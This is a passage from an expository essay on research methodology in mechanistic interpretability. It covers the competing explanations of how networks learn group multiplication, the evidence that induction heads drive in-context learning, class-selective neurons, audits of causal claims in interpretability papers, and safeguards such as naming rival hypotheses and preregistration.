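This is a lot of evidence for one circuit, but step 2 remained largely unexamined. A layer of ReLU neurons has no built-in way to multiply matrices. Chughtai and colleagues worked out the calculation for one-dimensional representations, but Wu, Jaburi and colleagues later objected in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024) that the ReLU computation had remained a black box. Chughtai and colleagues did recover the matrices $\rho(xy)$ from the hidden neurons almost exactly. This shows that the neurons hold this information about the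 product, but the network could have computed it without multiplying matrices.

### An algorithm that tracks single items

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) recreated the set-up and also saw activations concentrated on a few representations. They then looked at single neurons before the ReLU and noticed that $L$ and $R$ were nearly constant on the cosets of some subgroup.

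A neuron for $S_3$ shows how this could work. Suppose it checks whether the product moves the item in place 1 to place 3, and gives places 1, 2 and 3 the scores 1, 0 and −1. $L(x)$ is the score of the place from which $x$ fills place 3. $R(y)$ is minus the score of the place to which $y$ moves the item in place 1. The table gives $L(x) + R(y)$:

| | $y$ moves item 1 to place 1 | To place 2 | To place 3 |
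|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ fills place 3 from place 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| From place 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| From place 3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The sum is zero exactly when $x$ moves the item to place 3 from the place where $y$ put it, so that the product moves it from place 1 to place 3. When the sum is positive, the product does not make this move, and the network lowers the logits of the answers that do. Since the ReLU discards the negative values, other neurons have to cover those cases. Nine such checks are enough to identify any permutation in $S_3$, and 25 in $S_5$.

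Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on $S_5$ and 100 on $S_6$, and measured how closely each neuron follows the cosets of a subgroup $H$:

$$C_H = \frac{\text{sum of the variances within the cosets of } H}{\text{overall variance}}$$

A value of 0 means that the neuron is constant on every coset. For each neuron, they searched every subgroup (156 in $S_5$) for the lowest value. More than 99.2% of neurons scored below 1, and the vast majority of those scored below 0.000001. Searching so many subgroups makes chance matches more likely, but chance would hardly produce matches this close.

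Neurons that track the same coset affect the outputs in similar ways, with an average correlation of 0.81. For neurons that track different but related subgroups, the correlation is about zero, even though these neurons often share a representation. This pattern, which the matrix account doesn't predict, is good evidence that the network's units are cosets.

### The same interventions where cosets cannot apply

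Stander and colleagues tested the coset account by intervening on the networks. If the account is right, swapping the left and right input weights should ruin performance, because the two sides track different cosets. Reversing the sign of one side should also ruin it, but reversing both should not, because $L$ and $R$ would still cancel. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value should help, because it keeps the negative cases. Random noise should do more damage when it pushes the values up than when it pushes them down. All these predictions were correct.

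Wu and colleagues then repeated the interventions on networks that had learned addition modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the group of integers modulo 53 has only two subgroups, the whole group and the identity alone. These networks therefore cannot use a coset algorithm, so they serve as a null model.

| Intervention | Accuracy on $S_5$ | Accuracy on the 53-hour clock |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
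| Swap left and right | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse one sign | 0% | 0% |
| Absolute value instead of ReLU | 100% | 99.88% |
| Noise with average 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Noise with average −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

The pattern is the same in both columns. Wu and colleagues explain the absolute-value result by splitting the ReLU into two parts:

$$\text{ReLU}(u) = \frac{u + |u|}{2}$$

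In a later account of the $S_5$ networks, each neuron's ReLU output is the sum of $u/2$ and $|u|/2$, and the $u/2$ parts cancel when the network adds up its neurons. Replacing the ReLU with $|u|$ therefore roughly doubles the neurons' contributions, which makes an already accurate network more confident. Stander and colleagues had listed this result among the findings that the matrix algorithm fails to explain. It may well count against that algorithm, but a network that doesn't use cosets can show the same effect.

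Like the triple 6, 8, 10 in Wason's task, these interventions can rule out some explanations but not every rival to the coset account.

### Why the same weights fit both accounts

The $S_3$ neuron shows why finding a representation in the weights could not settle the dispute. Any permutation $x$ can be written as a 3×3 matrix $P(x)$, with a 1 in row $i$ and column $k$ if $x$ moves the item in place $k$ to place $i$, and 0 elsewhere. Row 3 then records which place fills place 3, and the neuron's $L$ is a weighted sum of that row:

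$$L(x) = 1 \cdot P_{31}(x) + 0 \cdot P_{32}(x) - 1 \cdot P_{33}(x)$$

These 3×3 matrices split into the trivial representation and the triangle representation. The trivial part of $L$ is its average over all permutations, which is zero because the scores 1, 0 and −1 add up to zero. $L$ therefore lies entirely in the triangle representation. An analyst who breaks the weights down by representation will attribute 100% of $L$ to the triangle representation, as the matrix account predicts, even though $L$ depends only on which item ends up in place 3.

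The outputs are just as ambiguous. Suppose a network counts, for each possible answer, how many of the three items that answer sends to the same place as the true product. The correct answer scores 3, an answer that differs by a swap scores 1, and one that differs by a rotation scores 0. Subtracting 1 from each score gives 2, 0 and −1, the traces in the matrix account. Subtracting the same amount from every logit doesn't change the output probabilities, so comparing outputs cannot distinguish this counting from matrix multiplication. Stander and colleagues make the same argument for larger groups.

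The coset account was also incomplete, because it did not explain why trained neurons use a single representation. Stander and colleagues say that they cannot explain this. A neuron with the scores 2, 1 and 0 would be constant on cosets too, but its average is 1, so part of it would belong to the trivial representation.

### How the neurons fit together

For single neurons, Wu and colleagues confirmed both observations. They prove that a function which is constant on cosets and also belongs to one irreducible representation must have the form

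$$L(x) = b^\top \rho(x)\, a$$

where $b$ is one of a set of points that the group permutes, such as the corners of the triangle, and $a$ is a vector that fixes the scores. What both earlier accounts had missed was how the neurons work together. In the new account, all the neurons in a circuit share the same $a$, and there is at least one neuron for every pair of points. The account also ties each neuron's effect on the outputs to its input weights.

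For $S_3$ this gives an invented network with nine neurons, one for each pair of places $i$ and $j$. If $s_k$ is the score of place $k$ and $b_k$ is the corresponding corner of the triangle, at distance 1 from the centre, the output is:

$$f(z \mid x, y) = -\sum_{i,j} \big(b_i \cdot b_{z(j)}\big)\, \text{ReLU}\big[s_{x^{-1}(i)} - s_{y(j)}\big]$$

The permutation $x$ fills place $i$ with the item from place $x^{-1}(i)$, and $y$ moves the item in place $j$ to place $y(j)$. The product $b_i \cdot b_{z(j)}$ is 1 if the answer $z$ moves the item in place $j$ to place $i$, and −1/2 otherwise. With the scores 1, 0 and −1, the correct answer gets 2, two wrong answers get 0.5 each, and the other three get −1. These numbers are the same for all 36 input pairs, because the output depends only on how an answer differs from the correct one.

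For the nine-neuron network, the matrix account predicts outputs of 2, 0, 0, 0, −1 and −1, which explain 80% of the variance in the real outputs. Replacing the real outputs with these predicted traces increases the correct answer's lead from 1.5 to 2, so the loss falls. Chughtai and colleagues found the same pattern in their trained network, where the traces explained 84.8% of the variance and using them in place of the real outputs cut the loss by 70%. They took the lower loss as confirmation of their algorithm. But the nine-neuron network shows the same improvement without multiplying any matrices, so the improvement can't confirm that the trained network multiplies them.

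The new account also explains why networks learned the standard representation much more often than another whose matrices are also 4×4. This had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues, who expected networks to prefer representations with smaller matrices. The smallest set of points that the group permutes has 5 members for the standard representation and 10 for the other. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair, so it needs 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second, and the networks typically had only 128. Ranking all the representations of $S_5$ by the size of this set gives the order of how often networks learn them. Wu and colleagues already had those frequencies, so they did not predict the order in advance. However, group theory fixes the sizes, which left them little room to adjust the account to the data.

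### Testing an explanation with a proof

Wu and colleagues also proposed a stricter test. If an explanation describes a network well, it should help to prove how accurate the network is with less computation than running the network on every input. A program called the verifier takes the explanation and returns a lower bound on the network's true accuracy. The bound holds even if the explanation is wrong, but a bad explanation usually gives a useless bound, such as 0%.

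The verifier builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and computes the correct answer's lead over the best wrong answer. It then calculates how much the real network's outputs could differ from the idealised ones. The lead in the nine-neuron network is 1.5. If the real network could raise a wrong answer by at most 0.6 and lower the correct one by at most 0.5, the lead could shrink by no more than 1.1, so the real network must still answer correctly. If the two limits were 1 each, the lead could disappear, and the verifier would not count that input pair.

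The explanation saves work because it describes a symmetry. The idealised network's lead is the same for every input pair, so the verifier has to compute it only once. The number of steps grows with the square of the group's size for the verifier, and with the cube for running every input. For $S_5$, the average time fell from 2.20 seconds to 0.75.

The verifier based on the new account guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 networks trained on $S_5$. For roughly half of the 100 it guaranteed nothing, although those networks were almost perfectly accurate. In many of these, Wu and colleagues found that either the neurons did not share the same $a$ or some pairs of points had no neuron, contrary to their explanation. They learned from the failed proofs that they had not fully understood those networks. Every network they examined, including the ones they couldn't explain, had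 the properties that the two earlier teams had reported.

The verifier based on the coset account returned 0% for every network, but this is weaker evidence against cosets than it looks. Wu and colleagues had to write the verifier for this rival account themselves, and they assumed the worst case wherever the account left something open, such as the exact scores. They acknowledge that some of these assumptions may have been unnecessarily pessimistic. So a high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but a low one may only mean that nobody has found a good way to turn the explanation into a proof.

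### Tests that would have separated the three accounts

A plot of each neuron's $L$ across the 120 permutations in $S_5$ could have separated the matrix account from the coset account at the start. If a neuron tracks one item, its $L$ takes at most five values, while an arbitrary combination of the 16 entries of a 4×4 matrix would usually take many more. The plot requires no new training, and Stander and colleagues first noticed the cosets in a histogram of this kind.

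The coset account is harder to distinguish from the new one because the two agree about single neurons. The natural test is to build a network from the explanation alone and compare it with the trained one. Anyone who tried this with the coset account would have found that it lacked the scores and the output weights, and would have had to invent them. Running the interventions on the 53-hour clock first would also have shown that they could not single out cosets.

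The dispute is mainly evidence of non-identifiability and provides little evidence about confirmation bias. Stander and colleagues started from the same concentration on representations that the earlier team had reported, but reached a different explanation.

### Induction heads and in-context learning

An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. If a text mentions "Mary Smith" and later "Mary" again, the head makes "Smith" a more likely prediction. In-context learning is a model's ability to use the text in its prompt to make better predictions, without any change to its weights.

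Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recount how the evidence linking induction heads to in-context learning developed. Olsson and colleagues (2022) found that induction heads form abruptly early in training, at the same time as in-context learning increases. This timing suggests that the heads may cause the increase, but some other change in the network could have produced both. Even if the heads caused the early increase, other components could be responsible for in-context learning later in training.

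Later findings complicated the link between induction heads and in-context learning. According to Biderman and colleagues, Singh and colleagues (2023) showed that in-context learning can be limited to an early stage of training. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) showed that language models rely less on induction heads for a task as they memorise that task in their weights. Biderman and colleagues still count induction heads as a success because researchers have followed the association through training and across settings. That judgement seems fair for the claim that the heads and in-context learning emerge together, but the evidence does not show that the heads account for most in-context learning in a large, fully trained model. The induction circuit that passed two of Shi and colleagues' three strict tests came from a model with only two layers.

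The main rival candidates are function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. Given the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", copying an earlier answer would produce "cold" or "short", but a head that encodes "give the opposite" could help the model reach "small". Predicting a repeated sequence of random tokens requires only copying.

Researchers could use these two kinds of prompt to compare the effects of ablating induction heads and function-vector heads. They would ablate each group separately, in equal numbers and from similar layers, leaving out any head that belongs to both. If induction heads are responsible for in-context learning in general, ablating them should seriously impair performance on both kinds of prompt. If they mainly copy, performance should fall much more on the repeated sequences than on the opposites. Repeating the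 test at several points in training would show whether one group takes over from the other.

To find out whether induction heads cause the early increase in in-context learning, researchers would have to change when the heads form. Biderman and colleagues describe an experiment of this type on another structure. Chen and colleagues (2024) manipulated when a language model developed an internal representation of syntax, and confirmed that this development led to a later jump in grammatical ability. If delaying induction heads also delayed in-context learning, while the rest of training went on as usual, coincidence would be a much less plausible explanation.

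### Class-selective neurons

A class-selective neuron in an image classifier responds strongly to one class of object and weakly to the others. One way to measure this is:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{m_{\text{top}} - m_{\text{rest}}}{m_{\text{top}} + m_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $m_{\text{top}}$ is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most, and $m_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all the others. A neuron that averages 0.9 on dogs and 0.1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. A researcher might naturally call it a dog neuron and assume that the network uses it to recognise dogs.

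Biderman and colleagues write that class-selective neurons, which respond mainly to one class of input, were a promising early candidate for interpretability, citing Zhou and colleagues (2015). Leavitt and Morcos (2021) then found that these neurons damaged the network's performance. Ranadive and colleagues (2023) proposed that the neurons are left over from early training.

The neuron does respond to dogs, as originally observed, but its selectivity shows only which inputs activate it, not how later layers use its output. The choice of images can also affect what a neuron seems to detect. Biderman and colleagues cite similar work on the language model BERT, in which neurons seemed to encode simple concepts partly because researchers had inspected them on narrow datasets.

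Ablating the dog neuron in a finished network would show whether that network relies on it, but not whether good recognition requires selective neurons. A network may depend on the neuron and still have been more accurate if training had spread the information over many neurons. Answering this means changing selectivity during training, for example by minimising:

$$\text{classification error} + \lambda \times \text{average selectivity}$$

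A positive $\lambda$ discourages selective neurons and a negative one encourages them. Networks trained with a positive $\lambda$ should be less accurate if recognition depends on these neurons, and more accurate if the neurons are harmful. Applying the penalty only late in training would test whether the neurons are a leftover, because if they are, the network should by then be able to lose its selectivity with little or no loss of accuracy.

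## What audits of published papers find

A few revised explanations are weak evidence about ordinary papers, because people write about them precisely when something has gone wrong. A broader picture requires asking the same questions about each paper in a set. The 2026 audits of interpretability research are small, and they mostly record what authors disclose, which is only indirect evidence of what those authors expected to find.

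### Ten papers and four questions

An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for a causal conclusion to follow from the data. For example, economists who compare the earnings of people who did and did not take a training course may assume that the two groups do not differ in other ways that affect earnings. They conventionally state this assumption, so readers can dispute it.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want interpretability researchers to state the assumptions behind their causal claims. For activation patching, they list three assumptions: the circuit includes every pathway that produces the behaviour, patching does not activate a dormant pathway, and the metric captures the behaviour of interest.

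An audit covered ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing, including the original papers on IOI and ACDC. One coder searched each paper and answered four questions.

| Question | Result for the ten papers |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim? | 2 explicitly, without stating its basis; 8 implicitly |
| Does the main text state identification assumptions? | 0 in a dedicated section; 6 in part; 4 not at all |
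| Does the paper include a test that could refute an assumption? | 0 yes; 3 only a partial check; 7 no |
| Does it treat a validation score as causal support without stating the assumptions? | 5 yes; 3 in part; 2 no |

The two papers that kept scores and assumptions apart were both critiques of existing methods. One was Makelov and colleagues' paper on dormant pathways.

Some of the codes are open to dispute. The coder found no test in the IOI paper that could have refuted an assumption. But Wang and colleagues' search for failures of completeness tested something close to the first of the three assumptions for patching, though they didn't call completeness an identification assumption. Lin and Liu also fault them for never engaging with a concern about parallel pathways that Makelov and colleagues published about a year after the IOI paper. Lin and Liu refer to 10 attention heads, but the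 circuit has 26. They did release the evidence behind each code so that others can challenge it.

Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and say that the results do not estimate how common these omissions are. Even a random sample of ten would give only a rough estimate. If 26% of all papers had a dedicated section on assumptions, a random sample of ten would have none with such a section about 5% of the time, since $0.74^{10} \approx 0.05$.

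### Thirty abstracts

For a larger audit, two people independently coded 30 papers, seeing only each paper's title, abstract, line of research, venue and year. Neither coder found a dedicated section on identification assumptions in any of the 30. That result was almost certain, because abstracts don't have such sections, but Lin and Liu treat it as their firmest. The other three questions make more sense for an abstract, but a coder still can't tell whether the main text supplies what the abstract leaves out.

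| Question | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Type of causal claim | 80% | 0.56 |
| Statement of assumptions | 57% | 0.26 |
| Test that could refute an assumption | 77% | 0.52 |
| Validation score in place of assumptions | 77% | 0.43 |

On the second question, the coders agreed about 17 of the 30 papers, and the kappa of 0.26 implies that they would have agreed about roughly 12 by chance. They disagreed about whether an informal remark on a study's limitations counts as partly stating an assumption. Lin and Liu argue that this disagreement strengthens their case because it shows that papers lack clearly recognisable statements of assumptions. It could equally mean that the rubric is vague. Agreement that the statements were missing would presumably also have supported their case, so the low agreement is poor evidence for it.

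The fourth question was whether a paper puts a validation score in place of assumptions, and the two coders disagreed on seven papers. The count is 19 papers (63%) if each disagreement is settled by the more lenient code and 26 (87%) if it is settled by the harsher one. Lin and Liu warn that the exact counts depend on such rules and that readers shouldn't treat them as measurements of prevalence.

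Further coding gives more reason for caution. When another person coded the 30 records, their agreement with the lenient results was barely above chance on assumptions (kappa = 0.08) and low on validation scores (kappa = 0.25). One author also coded 20 of the abstracts and found the substitution in 16. This author had not seen the earlier codes but knew which answer would support the paper's argument.

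Under the lenient rule, the substitution appeared in all six papers on sparse autoencoders and all three on causal abstraction, but in only two of seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu suggest that the literature on patching illusions has made researchers who use activation patching more careful. That is plausible, but seven abstracts are a small sample.

### A good score with an assumption missing

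Lin and Liu's main argument does not depend on these counts. They argue that a validation score measures the effect of an intervention, and that inferring the network's mechanism from that effect requires a further assumption, however high the score is.

Take an invented example with sparse autoencoders. Part of a network's activation consists of two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and the network's preference for "closed" over "open" is $2a + b$. One autoencoder returns a latent with the direction (1, 0), which a researcher labels "negation". Another, trained on the same network, returns (0.6, 0.8), which a second researcher labels "contradiction". Both directions have length 1. Adding one unit of each changes the preference as follows:

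$$2(1) + 0 = 2 \qquad\qquad 2(0.6) + 0.8 = 2$$

Both researchers found real causal effects of the same size. But to claim that the network itself represents negation along (1, 0), the first researcher must assume that the autoencoder recovered the network's own units, rather than one of many ways to divide up the same activations. Repeating the intervention on more prompts would give 2 again, which would make the score more precise without testing this assumption.

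A test needs other evidence, such as whether the same latents reappear when the autoencoder's size changes. Leask and colleagues (2025), whom Lin and Liu cite, checked this and found that about a third of the latents in a larger autoencoder were absent from a smaller one trained on the same model.

*Causality Is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects, as Lin and Liu do, to causal wording that goes beyond the evidence. It argues that observations, interventions and counterfactuals each support a different kind of claim.

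### "A circuit" and "the circuit"

In an appendix to their study of small XOR networks, Méloux and colleagues write that, as far as they know, no work on circuits explicitly states identifiability as an assumption. They argue that researchers usually take it for granted, and quote six papers that refer to "the circuit" for a behaviour, wording that may reflect an assumption that there is only one. Cammarata and colleagues (2021) write of "the curve circuit" in an image model, Wang and colleagues of discovering "the circuit", and Hanna and colleagues (2024) of searching for the circuit responsible for a task.

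This is weak evidence of what the researchers believed, because "the circuit" is also the natural way to refer to a circuit that has just been introduced. One of the six quotations labels a circuit shown in a figure, and another concerns a toy model, where researchers may well know the correct circuit. The IOI paper uses "a circuit" in its title, and its completeness criterion allows for redundancy.

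The appendix is also a list of examples that fit the claim, like a set of positive tests. To measure the habit, someone would have to draw papers at random, count both wordings, and check whether authors who write "the circuit" are less likely to look for an alternative. Still, the wording can mislead readers whatever the author intended, and it is easy to change.

### A proposal for continuous review

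Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) ask in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* how the field could routinely catch such problems. They open with the dispute over group multiplication because the conflicting papers had both passed peer review. Their main table lists four common pitfalls, each with something an auditor can check.

| Pitfall | What to check |
|---|---|
| An explanation fits the original data but fails on broader data | Try held-out and counterfactual inputs |
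| The authors show only favourable tasks or examples | Test random or complete sets of data and report failures |
| The authors omit sanity checks | Run the method on random models or scrambled labels |
| The evidence is only correlational | Ablate or patch the components |

Further advice in an appendix is that analysts should not assume that a network prefers elegant algorithms and should not project human narratives onto its components. The tables cite sources for the pitfalls but do not give the share of papers that fall into them.

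Lan and colleagues propose a public platform that would run alongside peer review. Researchers could post replications, negative results, partial results and comments on a single plot, and revise them at any time. The platform would also record which assumptions and experiments a claim depends on, and alert people following the claim if one of these turned out to be false.

Much of this material already exists but is scattered. Lan and colleagues mention an online forum comment in which a researcher re-examined the IOI circuit with causal scrubbing, a method that swaps activations between inputs that a hypothesis treats as equivalent. The recovered effects were only fractions of the original logit differences, and the researcher was unsure how to interpret them. The published IOI paper does not include these results.

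The platform has no community of users yet, as Lan and colleagues acknowledge, so there is no evidence on whether it would work. It would also depend on volunteers checking other people's results, which brings little prestige. Lan and colleagues hope that public portfolios of reviews would help.

### Passing a checklist

Lan and colleagues illustrate what an audit might involve with an imaginary study of a model that reads short patient descriptions and flags possible heart attacks. The auditors check the data, corrupted prompts and baselines, reproduce the main plots, and find no problems. They then notice that the study measures success only by the probability of the label "urgent". When they switch to the logit difference between "urgent" and "not urgent", several components that had looked important have no effect or a negative one.

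Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the model can answer "urgent", "routine" or some third word.

| | Logit of "urgent" | Logit of "routine" | Logit of the third word | Probability of "urgent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the patch | 0 | 0 | 2 | 11% |
| After the patch | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 27% |

The probability of "urgent" more than doubles because the third word has become less likely. But "routine" is now more likely than "urgent", and the logit difference has fallen from 0 to −0.5.

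Requiring every study to use the logit difference would not rule out wrong conclusions, because that measure can also mislead, as the negation example showed.

Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create "a false sense of rigor", and want guidelines to set minimal requirements that anyone can challenge and revise. Barez and colleagues similarly caution that the pass marks in their own evaluation framework may lack theoretical grounding.

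### Grading the IOI circuit

Mechanistic Validity, a website last updated in May 2026, grades individual claims about circuits against about 27 criteria. Its main pages list no author, institution or review process, so its grades are only as credible as the reasons given for them. It is still useful as a detailed attempt to grade a famous circuit.

The criteria fall into five groups. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* gives the IOI circuit these grades:

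| Type of validity | What it concerns | Grade | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct | Whether "the IOI circuit" is a coherent thing to study | Partial | Specificity to the task |
| Internal | Whether the circuit produces the behaviour | Causally suggestive | Specificity and confounds |
| External | Whether interventions have the expected effects, including in other models | Weak | Steering and other architectures |
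| Measurement | Whether the measurements are reliable | Partial | Reliability and calibration |
| Interpretive | Whether the evidence supports the interpretation | Strong | Exclusion of alternatives |

Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* defines five overall levels: proposed, causally suggestive, mechanistically supported, triangulated, and validated within a stated scope. A claim's weakest type of validity limits its level. The IOI circuit is "causally suggestive", the second level. To reach the third, it would need confidence intervals for its scores and evidence that ablating it reduces performance on IOI much more than on unrelated tasks. The *Case Study* lays out this comparison in a table of three circuits and four tasks, but only one of the twelve cells has a result.

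Asking for specificity seems right, since the circuits for different tasks can share a sizeable core. Other parts of the assessment are less reliable. It gives 87% as both the performance the circuit retains by itself and the loss from ablating it, but these are different measurements and can differ widely when a network has redundant pathways. The assessment also credits "Méloux et al. (2025)" with finding alternative IOI circuits, but their 2025 paper on identifiability studied small MLPs.

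The interpretive grade is the most doubtful. The *Case Study* says in one place that the evidence supports a claim about the algorithm, but reports in a later table that there is no valid evidence at that level. Among the interpretive criteria, the circuit does best on the coherence of its story. Coherence is desirable, but an analyst who favours a hypothesis will usually produce a coherent story whether or not it is true. It seems odd to grade interpretation "strong" when the exclusion of alternatives is "weak".

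Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies* compares IOI with 12 other claims. It rates seven of the 13, including IOI, as causally suggestive, three as only proposed, induction heads as triangulated, and two claims about toy models as validated. But it also rates the greater-than circuit as causally suggestive, while *Verdicts*, on the same website, gives that circuit as a typical example of the level above, so the boundary between the two levels isn't very clear.

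### Experiments that never reach a paper

Lin and Liu's four questions do not cover preregistration or negative results. *Mechanistic Validity* notes that Wang and colleagues had not preregistered the predictions behind the IOI role labels. Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, would require preregistration. An audit could count preregistered studies fairly easily. Counting the negative results in published papers would be less informative, because nobody could tell what share of all failures had been reported.

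Auditors can learn more by running a study's code than by reading the paper. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) did this with an AI system that checked 30 pieces of interpretability research produced by humans and AI agents. The system flagged 51 issues that human reviewers had missed, although an issue doesn't necessarily overturn a study's conclusion. Running the code also can't recover prompts or settings that researchers tried and then deleted.

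The absence of a section on identification assumptions is weak evidence of confirmation bias, because interpretability papers have no customary place for them and an author with no favourite hypothesis would probably leave them out as well. Confirmation bias would lead authors to omit a larger share of unfavourable results than favourable ones, and detecting this requires a log of every experiment. Suppose a log contains 20 results that favour the hypothesis and 20 that count against it, and the paper reports ten of the first kind and two of the second. That difference would be much better evidence of bias than a missing section. An auditor would still need to check whether the unreported runs had failed for ordinary reasons, such as a bug, and whether the authors had looked for bugs equally hard in the runs that supported their hypothesis.

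## Safeguards and how well they work

A complete log of experiments helps an auditor find selective reporting after the fact. Other safeguards apply earlier, while the analyst is deciding what to test. Hardly anyone has measured whether these safeguards make published circuits more accurate, so most of the evidence is about whether they can catch errors.

### Naming the rivals first

Before searching, an analyst can list other mechanisms that would produce the same behaviour, with an observation that would separate them. This guards against tests that every explanation passes, like 6, 8, 10 in Wason's task. The philosopher Karl Popper proposed a measure of how severe a test is, which Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy*, gives as:

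$$\text{severity} = \frac{P(e \mid h, b)}{P(e \mid b)}$$

Here $e$ is the evidence, $h$ the hypothesis and $b$ the background knowledge. Suppose three explanations of the hypothetical negation head are equally likely: it handles negation, it reacts to the word "not", or it dampens the latest adjective. All three predict a push towards "closed" after "The door is not open", so the severity is 1/1 = 1 and the result gives no reason to prefer one explanation over the others. Only the first predicts a push after "The door is never open" and none after "The door is not only open but wide open". That pair of results has a background probability of 1/3, so its severity is 1/(1/3) = 3.

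The best evidence for this safeguard is still Tweney's experiment, in which people who looked for two rules, DAX and MED, did much better than people who tested one. The safeguard takes some thought and a few extra prompts. It can't help with a rival mechanism that nobody has thought of. A colleague who favours another mechanism will probably write a better list of rivals than the analyst.

### Predictions fixed in advance

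Preregistration guards against forking paths and against researchers narrowing a failed claim without saying so. Without it, if the supposed negation head ignores "never", the final paper can call it a "head for the word 'not'", and readers won't know that the original claim failed. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that a claim which misses a bar set beforehand "cannot be silently re-scoped to a weaker form".

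There is also a philosophical case for preregistration. In *Preregistration and Predictivism*, Choi recounts a thought experiment by Patrick Maher in which Peter correctly predicts 99 coin flips, while Adel reports the same flips after seeing them. Both then predict the hundredth. We should trust Peter's prediction more, because his 99 correct predictions suggest that he has a reliable method, whereas Adel's reports are no evidence of an ability to predict. The argument only works if we can also see the predictions that failed.

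Some interpretability researchers now publish records of their predictions and results. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of merged models, lists 14 predictions fixed in advance, with a confidence level for each. Seven held, four failed and three gave split results. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) labels tests that fail a validity check "unscoreable" and counts them neither for nor against the hypothesis.

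The fullest example for circuits comes from Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*. They studied language models that write a minus instead of a plus halfway through a calculation and then do the remaining arithmetic correctly. They used 1,000 cases to find the layers responsible and a direction in the activations that carries the minus sign. They froze their predictions and pass marks in a version-control system before testing the predictions on 2,253 new cases.

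Of 29 predictions, 23 passed. One prediction was that subtracting the direction would hardly affect the model Phi-4, although its sign-writing layers were as easy to locate as any other model's. The subtraction flipped about 4% of Phi-4's wrong minus signs, compared with 13 of 14 for Llama-3.3-70B on the calculus problems. A random direction of the same size flipped 1 of 923 cases across the whole experiment.

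The study also shows that researchers who publish their predictions can still explain the misses after the fact. Agarwal and colleagues attribute Gemma's misses to the scoring sites they had frozen, and for Qwen they point out that the expected pattern returns one layer later. Both explanations may be right, but nobody predicted them. They also propose in their discussion that layers which always push for a minus yield to the intervention, while layers which amplify whatever sign the model has chosen resist it. Their own results fit this badly. They call Llama a pure amplifier, yet 81% of its wrong minus signs flipped on the calculus problems, compared with 37% for Qwen, their purest example of the other type. Because the predictions are public, readers can at least tell that this idea was not among the claims that passed.

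### When the plan has to change

Rubin mainly objects that researchers treat a preregistration as adjustable. Across five fields, about three-quarters of preregistered studies departed from their plan at least once. Each departure may be sensible, such as switching to a test that doesn't assume equal variances when the data violate that assumption. Forbidding such switches would sometimes force analysts to use an invalid test. But if switches are allowed, the choice of test depends on the sample, so nobody can calculate the procedure's real rate of false positives.

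Mahale ran into this problem after preregistering a comparison of defensible circuit analyses. One of the seven search objectives in his plan crashed on every run. Under his rule for choosing a circuit's size, no circuit qualified in 52% of the analyses. The rule discarded 78% of the analyses that used one metric but only 0.3% of those that used another. He kept the rule and reported the imbalance. The planned comparison with random circuits also gave a result in the wrong direction until he held circuit size fixed. This supports allowing extra analyses, as long as readers can see which ones came later. Mahale kept a dated list of deviations from his plan, noting for each whether he had already seen the affected result. He had also drafted two abstracts in advance, one for each outcome.

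Rubin accepts that a fixed plan can work where researchers know their test conditions very well, as in industrial quality control. Circuit analysts are closer to that position than psychologists are, because they can generate more prompts at will and rehearse the whole procedure on old ones. The objection is therefore weaker here, though surprises still happen, as when Mahale's objective crashed.

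Rubin also argues that, on Popper's view, an analyst's private motives don't matter. A hypothesis chosen because it fits the evidence can still face a severe test if that evidence was improbable and an accepted rival predicted something else. Other scientists can judge both conditions from public information. This is a good argument for naming rivals but a less convincing one against preregistration, because readers may find a result improbable only because they don't know how many sets of prompts the analyst tried. Rubin warns that a public commitment can make researchers reluctant to abandon a poor plan, and that a lucky guess can earn a theory undeserved credit.

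Evidence from other sciences is mixed. According to Choi, a prominent study that credited preregistration and similar practices with highly replicable findings was later retracted. Choi also cites a study that found no sign that preregistration prevents researchers from fishing for significance. The results are better for Registered Reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and accepts the paper before the data exist. Scheel and colleagues (2021) found positive results for 44% of hypotheses in Registered Reports in psychology, compared with 96% in ordinary papers. Researchers may choose the format when they expect a negative result, but this tendency would have to be very strong to explain the whole gap.

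None of this requires anyone to preregister exploration, and nobody could have found the IOI heads by following a plan written in advance. Choi describes a rule from psychology that researchers may not test a hypothesis on the same data that suggested it, and that exploratory findings stay provisional until new data confirm them. Rubin replies that the distinction between exploratory and confirmatory work has no agreed formal definition. Circuit researchers can still easily draw a workable line by counting anything run before the analyst fixed the plan as exploratory, and the paper should label it that way.

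Because many settings are defensible, two honest analysts could also preregister different ones, follow their plans exactly and contradict each other. In Mahale's study, one of the two most common claims placed the behaviour mainly in early layers and the other mainly in late layers. Making everyone use the same metric, the most influential single choice, reduced the share of conflicting pairs only from 73% to 59%.

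### Blind predictions on new networks

In circuit research, the data often exist already, so anyone can download GPT-2 small, run the decisive experiment, and register the prediction afterwards. Testing predictions on networks that nobody has examined yet avoids this problem. *Natural Ungrokking* reserves three training runs for a later replication and leaves the resulting networks unevaluated.

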